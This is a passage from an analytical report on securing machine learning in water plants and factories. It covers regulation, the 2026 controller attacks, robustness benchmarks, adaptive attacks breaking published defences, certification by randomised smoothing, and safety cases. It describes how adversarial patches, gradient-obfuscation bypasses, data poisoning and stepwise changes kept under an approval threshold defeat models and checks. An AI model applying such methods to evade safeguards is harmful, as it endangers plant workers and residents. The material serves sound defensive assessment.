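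The second principle also covers data leaving the plant. Network diagrams and control logic stay useful to an attacker for years. Pressure and flow readings usually lose their value quickly, but a model trained on them may preserve them for longer. CISA therefore prefers that plants push data out, through a one-way link where possible, without giving the outside system lasting access. This works for a model that forecasts maintenance, but a dosing model in a vendor's cloud has to send its answer back. The waterworks would need to run that model on site, have an employee enter each dose, or accept a connection that an attacker might use.

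Operators should demand that vendors list their software components, disclose where the models run, let operators control whether plant data is used for training, and allow AI features to be switched off. Vendors should also report signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A large power company can probably insist on these terms, but a town that buys a single controller has little bargaining power and may have to accept the vendor's contract or do without the product.

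Under the third principle, the operator assigns responsibilities and tests the model on separate equipment before connecting it to the plant. The agencies also recommend regular red-team attacks on AI systems in use, which the AI Act does not require of operators. They acknowledge that current AI standards mainly suit office systems, and that AI may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure.

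The fourth principle starts from the position that "humans are responsible for functional safety". CISA advises against letting AI actively control equipment without a person in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. But if the dosing model adjusts the pump every five minutes, someone would have to approve 288 changes a day and would soon stop reading them. The waterworks could require approval only for changes above 10%, but an attacker could then cut the dose by 9% five times in a row, which would lower it from 2.3 to 1.4 milligrams in 25 minutes and leave no chlorine in the water. The waterworks should therefore also limit the total change over a day.

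The agencies tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. A detector that checks the chlorine reading once a minute and raises a false alarm once in every 1,000 checks will raise about 525 false alarms a year. If one real attack or fault occurs in that year, the staff may well dismiss the alarm as another mistake.

The agencies also want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. The dosing controller could reject any chlorine dose outside a range of 1.8 to 3.0 milligrams and switch to a fixed dose. The upper limit works well, but the lower one is not always enough. On a normal day, a dose of 1.8 milligrams leaves 0.3 in the water, but after heavy rain, when the river water might use up 2.0, it leaves none. A separate chlorine sensor downstream, wired to stop the outflow when the level is too low, would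 protect the town in both cases without relying on the model.

### Where the duties are binding

CISA and its partners state that following their document is voluntary. NIST's two projects don't bind private plants either. Since August 2025, NIST has been developing overlays, which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, including predictive models and agents. In December 2025, it published a preliminary draft of a cyber profile for AI, which applies its Cybersecurity Framework to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. The overlays could matter more at a dam run by a federal agency, because federal agencies have to follow the catalogue.

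The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 covers energy, drinking water, waste water and parts of manufacturing, but generally leaves out organisations with fewer than 50 employees and at most €10 million in yearly turnover. The organisations it covers must manage their security risks, which includes controlling access, checking suppliers, preparing for emergencies and testing whether their measures work. Senior managers must approve the measures and can be liable for failures. For the most important organisations, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

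NIS2 requires a waterworks to assess the risks to all the network and information systems it uses, including any dosing model it relies on, though it doesn't list attacks on machine learning components. From December 2027, the AI Act will add specific duties for operators of high-risk systems. Until then, a regulator could fine a waterworks for ignoring the model, but would find it harder to prove that a particular test was too weak.

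The United States regulates by sector. *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the measures fragmented and federal regulation lacking. The electricity grid is the main exception. Under a 2005 law, the industry body NERC writes reliability standards for the high-voltage network, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission makes them mandatory. The cybersecurity standards require companies to restrict remote access, review security patches regularly, authorise changes to important systems and plan for recovery. Violations can cost more than $1 million a day. The standards were written for ordinary software, so it isn't obvious that a company must treat a model's newly trained parameters as a change needing authorisation.

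Water companies have much lighter duties. Since 2018, water systems that serve more than 3,300 people have had to assess their risks, including risks to their electronic systems, and write an emergency plan. They must review both every five years. The law doesn't require any particular measure, such as changing a default password. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems, but several states and water associations sued, and the EPA withdrew the instruction that October.

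### The White House orders of 2026

The White House published a national cyber strategy in March 2026. An executive order issued with it gave instructions to five federal departments, according to Threat Beat's *New White House cyber strategy calls for aggressively confronting adversaries*.

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, the main order on AI and cybersecurity, puts no duty on plant operators (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It required CISA's parent department to issue binding directives and guidance within 30 days to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems and give local utilities, among others, easier access to security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. Under the order, AI developers may let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners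 get them. The order rules out using this arrangement to create a compulsory licence for AI models.

It also created a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. The administration launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July, and it uses advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos (S&P Global, 2026). This should help with ordinary coding errors, but it will do less for the dosing model, whose weakness no patch can remove, or for a controller whose owner never set a password.

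The White House order of 26 August 2026, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, does impose prohibitions, but mainly because of a different danger. Greig (2026), in *White House bans foreign-made equipment for power generation over cyber backdoor concerns*, reports fears that foreign governments could reach equipment through hidden digital access. According to the law firm Steptoe's *National Emergency Declaration Imposes New Restrictions on Foreign Bulk-Power System Equipment*, the order bans new imports, transfers and installations of certain foreign equipment, components and software that the energy secretary considers an undue risk. The secretary must also look for risky equipment already on the grid and recommend remedies, such as isolating or replacing it. The White House numbers the order 14420, while the Federal Register's advance copy has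 14421.

The secretary has 120 days to name the equipment and manufacturers, according to the American Public Power Association, so the deadline is 24 December 2026. The ban could cover a machine learning component that comes with foreign control software. It wouldn't stop anyone from poisoning a model that an American company trained.

### The attacks on water systems

In 2026 attackers repeatedly broke into programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers on level 1. On 7 April, US agencies warned of a campaign by an Iranian-affiliated group, which had been using some of the internet addresses involved since January 2025. The agencies updated the warning on 22 July in the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The attackers used the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to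 controllers that were open to the internet. They copied and altered the control programs and falsified the data on operators' screens. At one site they left the ordinary functions running but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. The changes also disabled critical shutdown and alarm functions.

Four days after that update, hackers began trying to break into at least 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota, according to Akoto's *Iranian hackers and America’s Achilles heel on water* (2026). By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents. The attackers changed the controllers' network addresses and set new passwords, which locked out the owners, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Some places lost water pressure and others had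 flooding. Losing pressure is dangerous because it can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

On the same day, CISA (2026) reported that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. It later counted more than 100 internet-exposed systems that attackers had targeted in July. These were most often controllers connected directly to a cellular modem, as SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* explains, and at least 12 states reported attacks. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* reported no confirmed widespread contamination of drinking water. Some intelligence officials suspected Iran of the Minnesota attacks, but as of 4 August the federal government had not confirmed this, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota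 expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026).

Many of the devices had default passwords or none at all. The EPA had been warning water companies about default passwords since at least May 2024 (Fortune, 2024). It repeated the warning months before the July attacks in *U.S. Water Systems Should Strengthen Cybersecurity in Light of Middle East Activity* (2026), and told operators to limit their controllers' exposure to the internet. The advice was correct and took little effort to follow, but it did not prevent the attacks.

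Ignorance may explain some of this, since CISA points out that modems installed by operators, vendors or integrators may not appear in any records, so even a well-run waterworks could overlook them. The FBI and EPA add that outside contractors had given several victims similar network set-ups, which may have let attackers repeat a successful method. The operator is responsible for the plant, but a contractor who installs the same open modem for 20 towns has more influence over security than any one of those towns, as does a manufacturer that ships controllers without requiring a new password. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require products to be secure by default from December 2027.

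### Passwords before adversarial training

None of these official notices describes an attack on a machine learning component. At the example waterworks, an intruder who can reach the dosing controller can set the pump directly and has no reason to fool the model. Changing the password and disconnecting the controller from the internet would stop that intruder at little cost. Making the model resist false readings costs much more and would not have prevented any of the reported intrusions.

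Basic security also protects the fail-safes that a plant with a weak model depends on. A few lines of code in a controller keep the dose between 1.8 and 3.0 milligrams per litre. An intruder can delete them, as the attackers in the Iranian campaign did with similar safeguards, and the model's errors then reach the pump unchecked. A physical limit is harder to remove. A pump that can deliver only 30 kilograms of chlorine a day can't raise the dose above 3 milligrams per litre at the plant's normal flow, whatever signal the controller sends. But if the flow halves, the same pump can deliver twice that dose.

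The 2026 attacks are weaker evidence about plants that give models more control, because models that run equipment directly may still be too rare to attract attackers, and a good password may not stop a falsified sensor reading or a poisoned archive. Adding AI may also undo the basic protection. If a new dosing model needs a constant link to its vendor, the waterworks has to reconnect equipment that the FBI and EPA have just told it to take off the public internet. It is sensible for most small plants to close the open connections before giving a model control of anything dangerous.

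### Help, money and a call for mandatory rules

The federal government responded to the July attacks mostly by offering help. *White House launches water cybersecurity pilot in Texas* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot that will stress-test utilities and could become a national model. A Water Watch Center that opened in August had heard from more than 100 water systems by late November, and utilities in 26 states had signed up, according to *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026). The country has about 50,000 community water systems, so 100 is roughly 0.2% of them.

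In October the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, called on CISA to issue a binding directive requiring agencies to list their equipment, separate their networks, control remote access, keep tested backups and name an official accountable for all of it (Greig, 2026, *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*). The coalition cited attacks on "hundreds of water systems", though CISA's published figure is "over 100".

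The directive would bind only civilian federal agencies, which use more than 8,000 buildings with their own power, heating and access controls, so it would not apply to those water systems. The coalition has a good case for starting with the agencies, because a government watchdog found that two years after the deadline, only 7 of 22 had fully met a requirement to list such equipment. The same finding shows that an instruction from the White House doesn't guarantee compliance. The coalition hopes the directive would also signal good practice to private and local plants, but water companies have had such signals for years.

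A binding rule for waterworks would have to come from Congress, the states or an EPA with clearer legal authority. The economic argument for compulsion applies, because residents bear much of the harm when their supply fails. But the threat of a fine doesn't give a small town money to pay for security, and its residents would end up paying the fine. Experts quoted after the attacks in ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* asked for both. A rule limited to passwords and internet exposure would be cheap enough to impose on small plants too, and an inspector could check compliance in a day without knowing anything about machine learning.

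### Can the staff still run the plant by hand?

The FBI and EPA say that how badly an attack disrupted a water company depended partly on whether the company could switch to manual operation. They advise operators to practise switching and to test their backups regularly. Operators can also use manual control when a machine learning model fails, whether the cause is an attacker, a software fault or a flood.

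Manual operation requires people, and small plants have few. Suppose the example waterworks has three operators who each work 40 hours a week. They can cover only 120 of the week's 168 hours without overtime or outside help. If the town's water tower holds 2.5 million litres, the plant can stop for six hours at normal demand before the taps run dry. Someone who knows how to dose chlorine by hand has to arrive within that time. A company with 20 unstaffed pumping stations has a harder problem, and may have installed cellular modems to avoid sending people to them.

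Staff also have to recognise when they should take over. In the Iranian campaign the operators' screens showed false data, so a normal on-screen chlorine reading is weak evidence that the level is normal. Staff can check the level with a hand-held test kit, which costs little and needs no network connection. CISA and its partners similarly suggest training staff to check a model's output against other instruments and their own senses.

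Their principles include a warning that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. The better the dosing model works, the less often anyone sets a dose by hand, and after a few years the most experienced operator may have retired. The waterworks could keep its staff in practice by switching the model off for one day a month and dosing by hand, which would give up only about 3% of what the model saves. A waterworks that can't spare the staff for that day probably couldn't manage a week of manual control after an attack, and it should know this before letting a model run the pump.

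## How can anyone show that a learned component is secure enough?

A waterworks can switch the model off for a day to find out whether its staff can dose chlorine by hand. It is harder to test whether the model would withstand an attack, because an attacker may use a method nobody has tried. An assessor can attack the model and count the failures, calculate a guarantee that covers a limited set of changes, or check that the rest of the system stays safe when the model is wrong.

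### How well do the best models resist?

Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that a model still gets right under attack, and it means little without a threat model. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, assumes an attacker who knows everything about the model, may change each colour value in a picture by up to 8 of 255 steps, and succeeds by causing any wrong answer. Its main test is AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

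The ranking with the most entries uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Even with 300 million synthetic images added to its training data, the leading model in April 2026 classified only 73.71% of the photographs correctly under attacks within the limit, compared with 93.68% without an attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed that model first in June.

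RobustBench also lists an undefended model, which is right 94.78% of the time without an attack and 0% of the time under attack. This model is far from the best available, so comparing defended models with it makes the loss of ordinary accuracy look like only one percentage point. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with the best ordinary ones. The table puts Bunzel's reference values beside the leaderboard's results, including those from RobustBench's harder ranking with 100 categories. The ImageNet row comes from Bunzel and covers attacks limited to changes of only 4 steps.

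| Pictures | Model | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 categories | Undefended | 94.78% | 0.0% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 categories | Leading defended model | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 categories | Leading defended model | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | Average of 30 defended models | 73.12% | 46.69% | 91.00% |

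When nobody is attacking, the leading defended model on CIFAR-10 makes about 6.3 mistakes per 100 pictures, compared with 0.5 for the best ordinary model. The defence accounts for only part of this gap, because the best ordinary models often have stronger designs. Bunzel found that defended models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design, depending on the benchmark.

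None of these figures carries over directly to the camera that stops the robot arm. Accuracy counts a needless stop and a missed worker equally, though only the second can injure someone. The leaderboard also tests tiny changes to the whole image, whereas an attacker on the factory floor would change only part of it, by wearing a jacket. Resistance to one kind of change is a poor guide to resistance to another. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) found that leading models' accuracy against the worst of several kinds of change was 23.5 percentage points below their average robust accuracy across those kinds. It also cites a 2023 comparison in which models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose among nine kinds of attack.

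### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose testers attack the camera model 300 times and never succeed. If each attack had a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, all 300 would fail with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. The exact limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If every attack in a test fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. Showing that fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeds therefore takes about 3,000 failed attempts, and showing that fewer than one in a million succeeds takes about 3 million.

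The trials have to be independent. A camera that films one patterned jacket for ten seconds at 30 frames a second produces 300 pictures, but they amount to little more than one trial, because a pattern that fails in one frame will probably fail in the next.

The limit also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. Suppose a pattern generator can print 10,000 designs, and five of them hide the wearer from the camera. Testers who pick 300 at random have an 86% chance of missing all five, and would then correctly conclude that fewer than 1% of designs work. But an attacker who buys the same camera can try all 10,000 at home, find one that works and wear it every day, with a success rate close to 100%.

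A statistical test of security can't quantify the risk from attackers who search for a system's weaknesses. Crash testing doesn't have this problem because no adversary is looking for the car's weakest angle. Statistical security tests are useful mainly for comparing versions of a product or showing that known attacks no longer work.

### Why published defences keep failing

The remedy is to let the testers search for attacks too. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls for adaptive attacks, which testers design once the defence is complete and they know how it works. If the provider then changes the defence, the testers have to start again.

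The paper also recommends running many attacks and counting the model as wrong on a picture if any of them fools it. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on 30 of 100 pictures. Reported separately, each gives a robust accuracy of 70%. But if the two sets of pictures don't overlap, an attacker who can use either attack can fool the model on 60, so the robust accuracy is actually 40%.

Adaptive attacks have a long record of success. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that in 2018 researchers got past seven of nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Those seven obscured the gradient, which attackers use to calculate the most damaging change, but left the weakness in place. An attacker could still find it by approximating the gradient or by trial and error.

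By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test by its own developers. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen of these defences and broke them all. The attacks required no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Many developers had taken an attack that broke an earlier defence and reused it without adapting it to their own.

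One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the picture can alter which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient becomes useless. RobustBench's standard test measured a robust accuracy of 18.5% for one such model. Repeated searches, most of them without gradients, lowered this to 7.4%.

Standard tests can still mislead. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) explains that some newer defences add a dummy category beside the real ones. A standard attack pushes the picture into this category, the easiest wrong answer to reach, and stops there, although this does the defender no harm. The test greatly overrates the defence because it doesn't check whether an attack could produce a harmful answer. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks also get past the best defences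 that adjust a model's output after it is calculated, though the paper itself proposes another defence of that kind.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences against printed patches, so its results are the most relevant to a sticker or a jacket. Adaptive attacks easily bypassed one defence, SAC, while another, PAD, held up. The paper attributes PAD's success partly to a complex component through which attackers struggle to calculate gradients. Defences that relied on this difficulty have failed before, so an assessor should not treat PAD as secure just because it has not yet been broken.

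Good adaptive testing takes scarce experts, and Tramèr and colleagues insisted that nobody could automate it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do it. One agent had a 75% success rate against 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13% against real research code. The best result on real code was 21%. Those agents used models that are now far out of date, so current ones can probably do much better. Adaptive attacks that need less expert time would help small providers test their products, but would help attackers just as much.

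Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers that described a defence and published its code, but they could get the code from only 46 of them to run. Most failures came from outdated software or missing instructions. An assessor who receives a provider's test report without a working copy of the model may also be unable to check the results.

### A guarantee for small changes

A mathematical guarantee would end this contest, at least for the changes it covers. Randomised smoothing is the best-known method that works with large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee in its present form. It works like this:

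1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation s.
2. Run the model on all the copies and take the most frequent answer.
3. From the counts, calculate p, a cautious lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer.
4. If p is above one half, calculate the guaranteed radius R = s × Φ⁻¹(p).

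Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. With s = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. No change to the picture smaller than R can alter the most frequent answer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, with each pixel's brightness measured from 0 to 1.

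The proof considers the worst possible model. Changing the picture by a distance d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. Among all models that give the right answer on 90% of the original cloud, the one whose share of right answers falls most after this shift has a flat boundary at right angles to it. That boundary lies 1.28s from the centre of the original cloud, where s is the standard deviation of the noise, so the right answer keeps its majority as long as d is below 1.28s. The real model does at least as well as this worst case, so the guarantee holds whatever its design.

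The linear camera model from the robot cell is a good test of the formula. It has 10,000 weights of size 0.01, and its score for one frame with a worker was 0.6. Adding noise with s = 0.5 to that frame makes the score vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it stays above zero 88.5% of the time. The formula then gives R = 0.6, which is the frame's actual distance from the model's boundary. The attack that moved each pixel by 0.01 had a size of 1.0, which is larger than R, so the guarantee correctly does not cover it. Smoothing never changes a linear model's answers, but it is useful for deep networks, whose irregular boundaries make the distance hard to calculate directly.

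Nobody can calculate p exactly for a deep network either. Cohen and colleagues ran the network on 100 noisy copies of each input to pick the likely answer and 100,000 more to bound its probability, and accepted a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. If 300 copies all give the same answer, p is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for the 300 failed attacks, so R is about 1.16 for s = 0.5. Unlike those attacks, the noise really is random, and the theorem turns the bound on p into a claim about every attack within the radius.

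Their results on ImageNet show the cost in accuracy.

| Noise level s | Correct without attack | Guaranteed radius | Correct with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

Later methods do better. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) denoise each noisy copy before passing it to the model, and train the model to handle the errors that denoising introduces. They report the best results yet for this type of guarantee on three benchmarks, including ImageNet.

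Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture, far too long for a camera that has to stop an arm. A provider can certify a set of test pictures before sale, but those certificates don't cover the new frames that the camera films in service. The system could classify each new frame from 100 noisy copies, which took 0.15 seconds in the same experiments. An arm moving at two metres per second travels 30 centimetres in that time. With so few copies, the smoothed model also gave no answer on 12% of pictures. The controller would have to stop the arm each time, and an attacker could provoke such stops.

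*LipNeXt* (2026) certifies models with a billion parameters without random sampling. It argues that even a 0.1% rate of wrong certificates makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. That standard seems too strict for the robot cell, where attacks that the certificate doesn't cover are a much bigger worry.

### Why a sticker falls outside it

If a sticker covers 20 by 20 pixels of the camera's picture and changes each by 0.5, the size of the change is √(400 × 0.25), or 10, almost 16 times the radius of 0.64. Rotating an object also makes a large change because its outline crosses different pixels, even though people see the same object. If 1,000 pixels along the edges change by 0.5, the size of the change is about 15.8.

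Adding more noise won't help. Even with p = 0.99, a radius of 10 would require s to be about 4.3, more than four times the difference between black and white, and that much noise would hide the worker as well as the sticker.

The model may still answer correctly when someone wears the sticker, but the certificate is no evidence that it will. Cohen and colleagues proved that the guarantee can't extend beyond the radius in any direction if one knows only how often the model gives each answer on the noisy copies.

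Researchers are trying to certify robustness to more natural changes. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, shape the noise to follow the ways similar pictures differ, and report stronger guarantees along those directions. This could help with a worker who turns sideways, since the data contain many such workers. It seems less promising against an attacker's jacket designed to look unlike anything in the data. Certified defences against patches exist, but each assumes a particular kind of patch, and an attacker can use a different kind.

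### What could a proof be about?

Proofs about ordinary software now take much less human effort, because AI systems can write machine-checkable proofs about software libraries. Before that, experts spent 20 person-years verifying the core of a single operating system, seL4.

A proof needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. "The program never reads memory outside its own area" is precise and applies to almost any program. The specification for the camera model would have to be something like "the score is above zero for every picture that shows a person near the arm", and nobody can write down which pictures those are. If an engineer could define a person in terms of pixels, the company could program that definition and wouldn't need a learned component. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues,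 2025) describes the same difficulty in control engineering. Safety methods in that field assume systems that engineers have written out as explicit equations, but a neural network represents its task only implicitly.

Engineers can specify a narrower property, that the model's answer stays the same for all small changes to a given picture. Formal verification can prove this for some networks, but it doesn't prove that the original answer was right. It also tends to require small or heavily restricted models. One verifiable model on RobustBench, from a 2020 paper, has a provable accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 and an accuracy of only 44.73% without an attack. Verification tools can also be wrong. Talluri cites a study that found bugs in three established ones.

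Proofs that are easy to produce are most useful for the code around the model. For example, a proof might show that the controller cuts power within 50 milliseconds of a stop signal, for every possible score from the camera, or that no command can raise the arm's speed above a limit. Neither proof depends on what a person looks like. Both properties hold even when an attacker completely controls the model's output, provided the hardware works as the proofs assume.

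### Managing the risk outside the model

Raff, Benaroch and Farris go further in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* and advise most companies not to build robust models at all. They compare the mistakes that a defence causes with those it prevents. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, q the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost through the defence. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and all mistakes cost the same, the defence breaks even when

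z = A × q.

If the original model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the defended model must be at least 94.05% accurate to justify the defence. Attacks would be much rarer in the robot cell. If one person in 10,000 who approaches the arm wears an adversarial jacket, the company should give up no more than about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. The smallest average loss in Bunzel's comparison was 3.5 points, so on this calculation far more workers would be injured because of the defence than protected by it.

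The calculation's weakness is that it treats the attack rate as fixed. Attackers choose targets where attacks work, and a pattern that works on one camera may work in every factory that has bought that camera. If a successful attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the acceptable loss rises to almost 1 point, which is still less than the loss most defences cause.

Raff and colleagues instead recommend measures outside the model. A company can limit when it relies on the model's answer, for example by adding human-written rules that people can check. It can retrain the model regularly, so that an attack stops working before the attacker benefits. It can have people label a random sample of the model's inputs to estimate how often attacks occur. To prevent poisoning, it can digitally sign each training picture and its label, which exposes any later tampering.

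Frequent retraining and random checks suit a robot cell less well than the other measures. Each retraining would invalidate the test results and might require a new approval. Random checks are weak against rare attacks. At 30 frames a second, a camera records 864,000 frames in an eight-hour shift. Finding no attacks in a random sample of 300 shows only that fewer than 1% of the frames were attacks, and 1% is still nearly five minutes of filming.

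Raff and colleagues also say robust models are worthwhile in some situations, such as when attackers can obtain a product and take it apart. Outsiders did this to an antivirus program and reconstructed its list of harmless files. Attackers could also obtain a car, or a camera sold to several hundred factories. In 2023, Raff and colleagues considered poisoning unrealistic for most companies, but that judgment looks weaker now that Souly and colleagues have planted a backdoor with 250 documents.

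Safety-critical systems can use measures that most of the companies in Raff and colleagues' analysis don't have. A second sensor can stop the arm without relying on the camera. A safety filter can check every command before the arm carries it out. In one design that Ullrich and colleagues mention, the filter uses explicit equations to predict where a command would lead, so it can block any command that could end in an unsafe position. Simpler designs hand control to a conventional program once a reading crosses a threshold, but Ullrich and colleagues note that the system then gets less benefit from its AI.

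### A safety case for the robot cell

In a safety case for the robot cell, the main claim might be that if the camera misses a person, for whatever reason, that person will not be seriously injured. This claim can hold even if the camera can be fooled. The table shows how an integrator might support it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The camera usually detects people in patterned clothing | Adaptive attacks in the cell by testers who have the model's weights | A pattern that nobody tried |
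| The arm stops when anyone crosses the light curtain | Measured stopping times, and a proof that no camera output can prevent the stop | Someone bridges the curtain's contacts to avoid stoppages |
| The arm restarts only when the cell is empty | A restart button outside the curtain, with a full view of the cell | An employee presses it without looking |
| The arm can't hit hard enough to cause serious injury | Force measurements with a fixed speed limiter | A later customer fits a heavier gripper |
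| Staff notice an attack | Drills, and a record of every time the curtain trips while the camera reports nobody | Nobody reads the record |

The distances matter as much as the sensors. If a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second and the arm needs half a second to stop, the curtain must be at least 0.8 metres from the arm's reach. The person's jacket doesn't affect this distance, but a worn brake can increase it by making the arm take longer to stop.

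The restart button is needed because the curtain detects people crossing it but not people already inside the cell. If the arm restarted automatically when the camera detected no one, only the speed limiter would protect a worker whose jacket hid them from the camera.

### When the backup fails too

Engineers often multiply failure probabilities to estimate how often two safeguards will both fail. Suppose a jacket designed to fool the camera succeeds 26% of the time, about the failure rate of the leading CIFAR-10 model, and the curtain fails once in 1,000 crossings. If the failures are independent, both occur in 0.26 × 0.001, or 0.026%, of cases.

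Now suppose the integrator saved some wiring by running both signals through one controller, and there is a 1% chance that the attacker has taken control of it. The chance that both protections fail rises about 40-fold, to about 1.03%. Raising the camera's robust accuracy from 74% to 99% would reduce it only to 1.00%. For the price of a cable, the integrator could remove most of the risk by wiring the curtain directly to the arm's power supply.

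Protections can share more than a controller. Two cameras may have learned from the same pictures, one contractor may have set the same password on every device, and a maintenance worker may switch off both protections for the same repair. Layered software defences often share a weakness too. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested several combinations of weak defences and found them hardly stronger than their parts. Many adversarial examples that fooled one defence also fooled others.

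An assessor should therefore ask what single action by an attacker could defeat several safeguards in the safety case at once. A light curtain and a camera are a good pair because they work on different principles and only the camera uses a learned model. But they are in the same room, and someone with a key to the control cabinet can disable both.

### Standards and audits that fit the system

The AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of robustness but sets no figure, and a single figure would make little sense for both a robot cell and a medical scanner. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) proposes that providers first state which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model. A filter that selects videos for children should avoid letting harmful ones through, even if it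 blocks some harmless ones. For the robot cell, this would mean counting missed people separately from needless stops, and testing jackets as well as steam.

General standards would still cover shared terms and principles, while specific standards for each field would identify its main risks and suitable tests. A public collection of methods and benchmarks would supplement these standards, and providers could propose additions. The collection could keep pace with new attacks better than a standard that takes years to revise. However, a provider has an interest in proposing tests that its own product passes, so someone independent would have to decide which additions to accept.

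*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into concrete checks. The checks for robustness and safety include tests under extreme conditions, deliberately introduced faults, backup components and a way to hand control to a person. The only check it lists for attacks is whether the provider uses red teams to look for weaknesses. That is too little for an auditor to work with, because a red team that spends an afternoon with a published tool would satisfy it as well as one that spends three months with the model's weights.

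In the newest proposal, *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) drew 43 requirements for audits from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement. The practitioners also added a requirement missing from the literature, on components and services from outside suppliers. That omission is striking because most companies in the field build on other people's models.

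Agreement among practitioners doesn't prove that such audits find weaknesses, and nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real audits. But the idea behind them is sound. An audit should start from a claim specific enough to be disproved, such as "the camera misses no more than one in 100 people wearing any printed pattern, at distances of one to five metres, against testers who know the model". The auditor then judges whether the evidence supports that claim and states what the evidence doesn't cover.

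An auditor's conclusions depend on how much of the system they can access. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish between querying a system, inspecting its parameters, and seeing the documents, data and internal test results behind it. An auditor who can only query the camera model can't run the strongest adaptive attacks, and one who never sees the training records has little chance of finding a backdoor. An integrator who buys the model from another company may have no right to share its parameters or training records with an auditor, so it needs to negotiate that right before signing the contract.

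## Who pays when an attack causes harm, and who has to report it?

No test or audit can rule out every attack, so courts will have to decide who pays for the ones that succeed. Suppose a stranger puts stickers on a stop sign in an EU country. A driverless taxi misreads the sign and enters the junction, where a lorry hits it. The passenger's treatment and lost income come to €800,000. The carmaker put the taxi on the market in January 2027, with a vision model from an outside supplier. A taxi company runs the car, and the town maintains the sign.

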